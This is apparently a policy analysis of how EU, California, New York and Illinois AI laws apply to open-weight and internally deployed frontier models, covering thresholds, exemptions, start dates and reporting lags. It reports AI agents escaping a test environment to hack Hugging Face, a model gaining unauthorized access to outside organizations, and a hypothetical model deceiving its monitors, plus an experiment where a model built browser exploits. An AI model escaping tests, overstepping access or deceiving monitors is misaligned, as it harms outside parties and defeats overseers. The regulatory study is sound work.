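Two Chinese models from late 2026 show how much the laws' coverage depends on facts that the public doesn't have. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's December article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights.

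Neither model appears to have a public training compute estimate, and earlier models give only a rough idea. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. K3.1 Pro would have needed about 3.4 times as much compute to pass the EU threshold and 34 times as much to pass the state threshold. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen4-Max was trained on the same number, it would pass the EU threshold with more than 46 billion active parameters and the state threshold with more than 460 billion. It could plausibly have more than 46 billion, but 460 billion would be very large for a model that uses only part of its network for each token.

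| Training compute | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | Qwen4-Max (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 or less | EU: copyright policy and training summary, if the license qualifies. States: nothing | EU: the same two documents, technical documentation, information for other companies and an EU representative. States: nothing |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | EU: all duties. States: nothing | EU: all duties. States: nothing |
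| More than 10^26 | EU: all duties. States: at least the basic transparency report and incident reports | EU: all duties. States: all duties, because Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million |

Moonshot's position in the last row depends on its 2025 revenue and on whether a larger company controls it. Alibaba bought roughly a third of the company in 2024, which may not be enough for control.

The European Commission's first list of companies that signed the Code of Practice, from August 2025, included neither Moonshot nor Alibaba, and neither appears to have signed since. The Commission warns that providers that do not sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. No filing by either company on these two models appears to be public, but the companies may still have filed, because such documents go through the Commission's confidential platform.

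Moonshot has disclosed some safety information anyway. The Next Web reported that the company removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent. If training K3.1 Pro took fewer than 10^25 operations and the model has a qualifying license, the EU didn't require Moonshot to document those results.

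### Openness as a substitute for reporting

Open-weight models are now capable enough for these omissions to matter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an Epoch AI experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. In an offline sandbox, the model worked backwards from the fixes to build webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, without human help and for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

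The experiment also supports the main argument for the exemption, that people can examine an open model for themselves. The Act's recitals treat a model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Outsiders can run as many tests as they can afford without asking the developer, and no company can later change or withdraw the version they tested. They can study the model's internal workings. They can also remove its safeguards to see what a determined attacker could do with it, which customers of a closed model usually can't do. In these respects, the weights are better evidence than a developer's summary of its own tests.

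The exemption also helps volunteers and small research groups, who might not release their models if they had to write and maintain documentation for regulators. But a company worth billions of dollars can use it too, and can sell optional services alongside the free model.

Published weights don't replace every kind of report. Outsiders can use them to count a model's parameters but not the tokens it was trained on, so they can't calculate its training compute from the weights alone. The weights also don't show what the developer tested before release, what it found, how it used the model internally or whether anything went wrong. Outside tests cover only the copy that the researchers downloaded, and a modified version may behave very differently.

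A larger weakness is that outsiders usually get the weights on the day everyone else does, so they may discover a dangerous ability only when the developer can no longer take the model back. A closed model's developer could still add safeguards or suspend access. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models. Yet the EU doesn't require it for either kind of model below 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and it exempts only open models from documenting the tests that their developers choose to run.

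## Models used only inside the companies that build them

Transparency laws mostly require companies to publish information about a model when they release it, so a company can use a model internally for months before it has to publish anything about it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed, though no law required them to, that they had unreleased models that beat their public ones on internal measures.

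### What the companies' charts show

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published a chart of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after its main training run but before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-back portion of OpenAI's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026).

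OpenAI also plotted an internal model from November with a loss of 0.732. Its strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's charts. Cotra and colleagues found that the loss of OpenAI's released models has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, the internal model is a little over two months ahead of the public one.

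On December 4, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded with the same kind of chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Anthropic also gave their scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of several benchmarks.

| Anthropic model | Status on December 4 | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
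|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | Unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | Unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | Unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

By September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored higher than Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. The November internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, a larger gain than the 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. According to ifeng (凤凰网), Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic has deployed internally, so the company is already using it, not only testing it.

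The two companies' loss figures are not comparable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss also depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens. It also doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's older Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's chart therefore gives only a rough idea of what its internal model can do.

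Some internal models may never reach the public. In August, Anthropic said its staff "heavily" used an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release it at the time. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, as thezvi reported in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It is unclear whether Model 2 is one of the three models on the December chart.

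Neither company appears to have published the training compute of these internal models. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single training run. If Anthropic's internal models are below that threshold, the state laws require no records on them.

### Why internal use carries its own risks

A model can be more dangerous inside the company that built it than in a public product, even if its weights are the same. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Customers rarely get this access. An employee with the right permissions could cause harm with such a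 system, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

If an internal model writes training code or generates data for its successor, its flaws could also affect a product that people use a year later. A company can use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

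Outsiders learn about a public model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and news coverage, but they have none of these sources for an internal model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with other high-risk industries. Nuclear inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies must submit trial plans before they begin testing.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also acknowledged that the public, outside experts and governments needed more information than they had, and it volunteered figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

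### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface, software tools and access to files. The duties to assess risks and report incidents apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the Act's clearest wording on internal use concerns systems. Whether the Act covers a model used only internally therefore depends largely on how it relates models to systems.

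Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examined the arguments on both sides. He concluded that the Act arguably covers most internal use but called the question open.

Under Article 2(1)(a), the EU AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying a model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. This most naturally means selling a model or releasing it to the public.

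Pistillo notes a broader reading. The Commission's guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and another EU regulation, on products linked to deforestation, defines the same phrase to include use in a trader's own business. By analogy, a company that gives a model to its staff in Europe would be placing it on the market. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

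He also cites the Commission's guidelines, which give use for "internal processes" as one example of placing a model on the market. This example probably doesn't cover every internal model, because the Commission's FAQ describes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others.

Article 3(11) of the EU AI Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, including "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that gives its European staff an internal coding agent seems to fit this definition. The Act also applies to organizations in the EU that use AI systems, and to systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. It could therefore apply if a company ran a research agent in California and sent the results to colleagues in Paris. A company that kept both the agent and its output away from its European offices would have a better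 argument that the Act doesn't apply.

However, Article 2(1)(a) refers to putting systems into service but not to putting models into service. A company could accept that its internal agent is a system under the Act and still deny that it has any duties for the model inside it.

Under Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph, a provider's model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for coverage. A model can't do much research without tools and permissions, so nearly all serious internal use involves a system. On this reading, the duties for Anthropic's November model would begin once the company's European staff started using it through an agent, if they have access to it.

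The same recital contains the best argument against coverage, because it excludes "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, but a company contesting coverage would probably start with it. A model that only drafts agendas for internal meetings easily fits the exclusion, but it is less clear whether a model that writes most of the code for a public product does. The company could argue that the model isn't essential because its engineers would manage without it. The Commission could reply that the company couldn't deliver the product in its current form or on its current schedule without it.

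Recitals also carry less legal weight than articles. They can help courts interpret a provision but can't override it. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it reaches the market. A company could therefore argue that its internal research model is not legally a general-purpose model. Recital 97 describes the exclusion more narrowly, covering models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities, but the word "sole" does not appear in the article. The exclusion ends when the company places the model on the market, so whether it applies still depends on whether internal use counts as placing it on the market.

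Pistillo's final argument for coverage is that if the Act covered internal systems except those built on general-purpose models, companies would have duties for their weaker internal tools but none for their strongest. He acknowledges the possible reply that legislators intended lighter duties for general-purpose models anyway.

### The exemptions for research and testing

The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.

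Under Pistillo's narrow reading of the research exemption in Article 2(6), a model that a company also plans to sell doesn't qualify because it has more than one purpose. A recital separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act doesn't exempt once the resulting system is in use. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. There, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production and finding new uses for a substance.

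Applied to AI, this would exempt small models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly in order to study that behavior, and models they build only to understand how neural networks work internally. It would not exempt a model that a company uses to improve its reinforcement learning or to get more computation from its chips, so the Act would usually still cover the use of AI to build better commercial AI.

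The comparison with chemicals has limits, as Pistillo points out. Scale is an unreliable test of what counts as scientific research, because some research, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. In the EU's data protection law, scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. The purpose of research can also change. An AI system might discover a new training method that looks like pure science, and the company might use it in its next product a few months later.

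Pistillo argues that the Article 2(8) exemption ends when a company starts using a system internally, because the system is then in service. On this reading, training a model and testing it beforehand would be exempt, but using it to write the company's software would not. Companies often test a model and use it at the same time, however. Engineers may try a new model on real work to find out how good it is, and no single day marks the end of testing. It is also unclear how much of a model's training the exemption covers.

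### What the Code of Practice requires before release

Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept duties that begin before a model reaches the market. They must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, and may continue developing or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, which is especially relevant to models used internally.

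Regulators receive less complete documents about models that companies use only internally. A company's Safety and Security Framework covers its general procedures, at a level of detail described in the Code as high-level. The Safety and Security Model Report contains the detailed evidence about a particular model, including its capabilities, its evaluation results and how the company has used it to develop other models. The company must submit this report only when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a model that stays in-house, the AI Office would learn about the general policy and any serious incident, but not what the model can do.

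If Recital 97 means that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report would be due much earlier. Otherwise, the company could use the model for years without submitting one. A company that plans to sell the model later must assess its risks throughout development, but the AI Office receives the results only at the end.

Some internal models may also be covered as versions of a released model, because the Commission counts a provider's further training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The company would then have to update the existing Model Report if the changes were material. A model trained from scratch would not be covered this way.

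### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The scope of these exemptions became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Euronews first reported this in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

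The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent the questions after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. By early December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

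*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. Some argue that its research exemption, Article 2(6), excludes internal testing. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption is a weak basis for that argument, because a company that tests the hacking skills of a model it may later sell is doing product-oriented research and didn't build the model solely for science.

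Article 2(8) is a better basis, because it expressly covers testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission would have several possible answers:

- **The model was already in service.** If staff were using the model for ordinary work when the incident happened, the exemption had already ended on Pistillo's reading.
- **The model was a version of a released one.** The Commission could then treat the test as part of the life of a model that the Act already covers.
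- **The test reached the real world.** Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this as testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and neither company appears to have intended its model to leave the test environment.
- **The companies signed the Code.** OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first signatories, and the Code's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life. Even so, the Code explains how to comply with the Act and can't extend the Act to models outside its scope.

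The information requests alone don't show which of these arguments, if any, the Commission accepts. Both companies sell models in Europe that the Act clearly covers, so the AI Office can ask about their security and monitoring without deciding whether the internal tests were exempt. It would probably have to decide that before fining either company over the tests.

### Internal use under the state laws

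The state laws mention internal use directly, so they avoid much of this uncertainty. Under these laws, a company's own staff are not a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment and never triggers a public transparency report. The state instead learns about internal use from confidential incident reports and from summaries of internal use that large frontier developers submit.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes its general approach to assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". Any report to the state about a critical safety incident must indicate whether the incident was associated with internal use.

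Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it, how much work it does or how far the company relies on the results. These measures can conflict. A company might let 400 employees ask a new model occasional questions, and later have ten engineers supervise 5,000 copies that write code around the clock. The second use involves fewer people but far more work, and probably more risk.

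In practice, companies will have to decide what the word means when they write their frameworks. A company could define it broadly, as any use outside the team that built the model, or so narrowly that its own use rarely qualifies. Frameworks are public, so outsiders could criticize a definition that appears there, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly require companies to include one.

The duty to provide confidential summaries covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, whether or not the use is extensive, but it applies only if the company has made an assessment. A company that thinks its use is not yet extensive might postpone its review and have little to summarize.

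The following table shows how these rules apply to an unreleased model that a large frontier developer uses in its own work, assuming the developer has signed the EU's Code.

| Record | Model above 10^26 operations | Model between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency report (public) | Only on release | None |
| State internal-use summary (confidential) | Yes, for any assessment the company has made | None |
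| State incident report (confidential) | Yes, if the event meets the definition | None |
| EU Model Report (confidential) | When the company places the model on the market; whether internal use counts is disputed | Same |

The public receives no report specifically about an internal model before its release, regardless of its training compute. The state receives one only if that compute meets the 10^26-operation threshold, which most of Anthropic's 2026 releases did not reach. A developer below the revenue threshold would have to send the state only incident reports.

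### Changes between assessments

Kwon and Casper argue that the rules on internal use have three gaps: their scope is unclear, some require assessments at fixed moments although internal systems change all the time, and regulators lack the information to oversee what companies do.

A company that sells a model has reasons to keep it stable, because customers build products on it and want to know when it changes. An internal model has no such customers, so engineers can retrain it on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or make separate versions for different teams. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report.

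Small changes can add up quickly. If weekly updates each let an internal agent complete 5 percent more work, it completes about 80 percent more after 12 weeks:

1.05^12 ≈ 1.80

A quarterly summary would include only the starting point and the result, and only if the company made a new assessment. The state laws let a large developer set its own criteria for when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. A company could therefore apply its criteria to each update separately and never have to disclose anything.

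The EU's Code handles this better in principle because it links reassessment to dates and also to events, such as giving a model new tools or more computing power to run on. But a signatory has to update its Model Report only when it has reasonable grounds to believe the changes have materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The company makes that judgment, and the AI Office may have no independent way to learn of the changes. The duty also does little for models that remain in-house, because it applies only to Model Reports that companies already had to submit.

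### What regulators can find out

To establish that a law applies to an internal model, a regulator may need to know how much compute the company used, what the model can do and how staff use it. But the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it is clear that the law applies. Kwon and Casper argue that this breaks the normal order of enforcement, in which a regulator first establishes jurisdiction, then requires disclosure and finally checks compliance.

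The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill bans deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company that never released its model could therefore ignore the bill's requirements, and officials might find out only if an employee told them.

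The argument also applies to SB 53. California has no register of frontier developers, and New York's will identify large developers but not list their internal models. If a company doesn't disclose a model, the state has no particular reason to ask about it. Employees can help in California, which protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

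The problem is less severe for well-known companies. California officials can suspect, without seeing a secret document, that Anthropic and OpenAI have trained very large models, and they can write to both and ask. The AI Office could also question the two companies because it already knew who they were and what had happened, though it had learned of the incidents from the companies' own disclosures. The circularity is most serious for little-known developers and for models that a well-known company hasn't mentioned.

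Even when a state receives information, officials can't easily check it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of risk assessments, not the underlying test results or logs. Neither law gives the state a technical way to test whether a summary is accurate. An official who reads that a model "did not exceed our threshold" might not be able to tell how hard the test was, or whether the company tested the version its staff used.

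Voluntary access can provide more detail, but the company sets the terms. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it covers internal use more explicitly than earlier laws. Kwon and Casper agree that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the most explicit of the frameworks they compared, and that the quarterly summaries are the most frequent reports. The AI Act never uses the phrase "internal deployment", so its coverage depends on a chain of definitions and a recital. The federal bill could not really be enforced against a model that stays inside the company. By contrast, SB 53 requires a large developer to consider internal risks and to tell a public authority about them before any release.

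The state laws' coverage of unreleased models is a real advance, and critics who describe the laws as covering only released models are wrong. But this defense of the laws is strongest for large developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, assess their risks carefully and report them honestly. It doesn't answer the objections about smaller training runs, vague terms or unverified summaries.

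### Reasons to protect research

Legislators had good reasons to treat research differently from products. Developers train many experimental models that don't work, and regulators would learn little from a report on each, though writing them would take time. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line between research and deployment could burden legitimate research. Reporting every new version would be especially impractical for models that engineers change every day.

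Safety research also needs protection. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people or pursue a hidden goal to test whether their methods detect it. If a law treated such a model like a commercial product, the researchers might have to justify making it dangerous, even though that was the purpose of the experiment. The narrow reading of Article 2(6) would still exempt this work.

The EU's treaties also commit it to strengthening Europe's scientific and technological base, and Pistillo notes that advanced AI may speed up scientific discovery. Rules that made internal use risky or expensive could lead companies to keep their best research tools out of their European offices.

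Confidentiality is another concern. Pachocki said that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. More detailed reports on internal models could reveal training methods and help rivals catch up, which might speed up the race that many safety advocates want to slow. This is a good argument for keeping some reports confidential, as the state laws and the EU do, but a weaker one for not requiring them.

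Much of the case for exempting research assumes that accidents will be contained. Pistillo suggests that lawmakers may regulate scientific research less strictly because controlled conditions limit the harm an accident can do. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both running tests when their models reached outside organizations. If a model can break into another company's computers during a test, the conditions are not controlled, whatever the purpose of the research.

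## Start dates, grace periods and reporting lags

A developer may not have to report on a model for months or years, even if the model meets every test of compute, revenue and use. Some duties haven't started yet, and the EU gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply. Once a duty applies, the reporting deadline determines how old the information is when someone receives it.

### When each law starts

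| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models placed on the market from that day |
| January 1, 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce the EU duties |
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; the Illinois law, except frameworks and audits; California's yearly incident reports |
| August 2, 2027 | EU duties for models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 |
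| January 1, 2028 | Illinois frameworks and audits; New York's yearly incident reports |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first Illinois incident report |

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under Article 113, the duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the article on fines did not. For the next year, the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or fine them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

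Providers still had to notify the Commission of their most advanced models and reduce the risks. The AI Office and providers discussed compliance in "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office still prefers these dialogues and keeps its formal powers, which include demanding access to a model for testing, for cases where the dialogues aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information 22 days after the powers took effect.

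SB 53 does not specify a start date, so it took effect on January 1, 2026, under California's default rule for ordinary bills, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, so companies had about three months to prepare.

New York's start date has caused more confusion. The original RAISE Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the 90 days ended on March 19, 2026. She signed the amendments eight days later. The New York State Senate's text of the amendments moved the start to January 1, 2027, so the stricter original version appears to have been in force on paper for about a week.

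Some summaries give other dates. Palfreyman (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, told company lawyers in January to prepare for a 2026 start, which was reasonable because the governor had not yet signed the amendments. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 1, 2027, which contradicts the amended text.

Law firms also disagree about when Illinois's law takes effect. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for the whole law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2027 for the law but 2028 for transparency reports and audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and the audits as starting in 2028.

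The text published by the Illinois General Assembly best supports Davis Wright Tremaine's reading. It sets 2028 dates for the framework and audits, and requires disclosure statements from January 1, 2027. It sets no separate date for transparency reports, internal-use summaries or incident reports, so these requirements presumably start when the law takes effect in 2027.

The Illinois transparency reports could still be weaker in 2027 because they must summarize the risk assessments a large developer carried out under its framework, and Illinois won't require a framework until 2028. Most large developers will already have one, though, because California requires it.

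### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, by 12 or 16 months depending on the type of system, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that technical standards for these systems were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The amendments did not postpone any duties for general-purpose models.

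The amendments did change how companies that build general-purpose models are supervised. With some exceptions, the AI Office is now the only authority that supervises AI systems when the same corporate group built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff about such a system. These powers concern systems, but officials inspecting a chatbot or a coding agent could also learn something about the model inside it.

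### Older models under EU law

Providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps this deadline.

The group includes most of the leading models of early and mid-2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. It also includes open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days too late to qualify for the extra time.

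Few of the closed models are likely to still be on sale in August 2027. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, a year after releasing it, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same month. Providers presumably never have to document models they withdraw before the deadline, so the two-year delay will permanently exempt many closed models.

Open-weight models stay in use longer because people keep their copies. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so if Meta still offers it in August 2027, Meta will have to meet the full set of duties for it, even though the model will be three years old. The record may still be incomplete, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines let providers of older models leave out information about training data that they no longer have or could recover only with disproportionate effort, as long as they disclose and justify the omission.

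Updated versions are harder to classify. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* covers two straightforward cases. If the original and the modified version both reached the market before August 2, 2025, the 2027 deadline applies to both. If both came later, neither gets extra time.

The difficult case is a model released before that date and updated after it. Suppose a provider released a model in May 2025, then trained it further to produce a much more capable version in March 2026. The Commission treats a provider's later training as continued development of the same model, so the provider could argue that the new version also has until August 2027. The Act's wording helps this argument, because an older high-risk system loses its protection if the provider significantly changes its design, but the paragraph on general-purpose models has no such condition.

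The Commission could reply that the 2026 version differs enough to be a new model. When enforcement began in August 2026, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) still advised providers to work out which of their models the rules covered and to document their reasoning.

### Older models under SB 53

California's law has no grace period for older models, but it doesn't require transparency reports on them either. The text in AGORA requires a report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a developer never has to publish one for a 2025 model that hasn't changed since its release.

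The other duties do apply to older models. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and large developers' frameworks cover all of a developer's frontier models. An older model can also make a company a frontier developer, as Grok 3 did for xAI on the day SB 53 took effect.

A substantial modification triggers the same report as a new model. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so developers decide for themselves what counts, and only large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide.

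Further training can also bring an older model under the law for the first time. If that training takes a 2025 model's total past 10^26 operations, the result is a new frontier model, and the developer must publish a report when releasing it.

Publishing the weights of an older model probably doesn't require a report. If a company has sold access to a model since 2025 and lets people download it in 2026, the model is neither new nor modified. But the risks may change considerably, because users can then remove its safeguards.

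The New York and Illinois laws use the same trigger, so neither will require developers to publish reports on models that they released in 2026 and leave unchanged. The public will lose little information, because California already requires reports on the frontier models among them.

### Delays that recur

The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can stay below the threshold long after its sales rise sharply. Suppose a frontier developer starts selling a model in July 2026 and earns $50 million a month. Its revenue is $300 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, so it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028. By then it has been earning at a rate of $600 million a year for 18 months.

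Other delays come from the reporting deadlines themselves.

| Record | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Other critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same | Same |
| State's yearly report on incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

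Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the 72-hour limit considerably shorter than California's. The difference matters most when a similar incident could soon happen at another company. But after three days, a developer may not yet know what went wrong. All three states let developers amend their reports later but don't require it. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also requires developers to provide updates until they resolve the incident and to submit a final report afterward.

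All of these deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, has good reason to believe that it occurred. OpenAI's agents had been escaping their test environment for months before the attack on Hugging Face. If such escapes were reportable, a developer that didn't notice them would not miss a deadline.

Internal-use summaries can also be old when they arrive. If a company finishes a risk assessment the day after sending a summary, the state may not hear about it for three months.

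The public waits longest for information about incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services reports once a year on the incidents it has reviewed since its last report, so an incident reviewed just after a report comes out won't appear in one for about a year.

### A timeline for one model

Suppose a company with billions of dollars in revenue has signed the EU's Code and plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sell it in California and Europe. The company assesses the risks of using the model internally soon after its staff start using it, and reports to California every three months from then on.

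| Date | Event | Who receives a record |
|---|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | The company finishes its training plan and estimates the compute | Nobody yet |
| January 26 | Deadline for notifying the EU | AI Office: notification with the estimated compute |
| February 2 to April 30 | Training | Nobody |
| May 1 | Staff start using the model | Nobody |
| June 24 | Staff discover that the model deceived its monitors two weeks earlier, in a way that meets SB 53's definition of an incident | Nobody yet |
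| July 9 | California's incident deadline | Office of Emergency Services: incident report |
| July 31 | First three-month deadline | Office of Emergency Services: internal-use summary |
| October 1 | Release | Public: transparency report. AI Office: Model Report |
| January 2027 or later | California's first yearly report | Legislature and governor: anonymized information about incidents |

The AI Office learns that the model exists about eight months before the public does, but until then it has little more than a compute estimate and the information that came with it, unless it asks questions. California first learns of the model from the incident report. Without the incident, it would have heard nothing until the first summary at the end of July, three months after staff began using the model. If the company had chosen a six-month schedule, that summary would have been due on October 31,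 after the release.

The public gets its first required record of the model five months after internal use began, although the Commission could reveal the model earlier in its list of models with systemic risk. Information about the incident becomes available almost seven months later at the earliest, and the yearly report doesn't identify the company or the model.

New York and Illinois receive nothing about this model in 2026. From January 2027 the company must file disclosure statements in both states, but these cover the company and its owners, not its models. If the company still uses the model internally, it would send later risk assessments to both states. If it had followed the same plan a year later, it would have had to report the incident to both states within 72 hours.

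### Reporting intervals and the pace of releases

In 2026, companies replaced their models faster than some of these reports will appear. Anthropic's three unreleased models were spaced about a month and a half apart. At that pace, a company would build about three newer models during the five months of internal use in the timeline, and a three-month summary could describe a model its staff had already stopped using.

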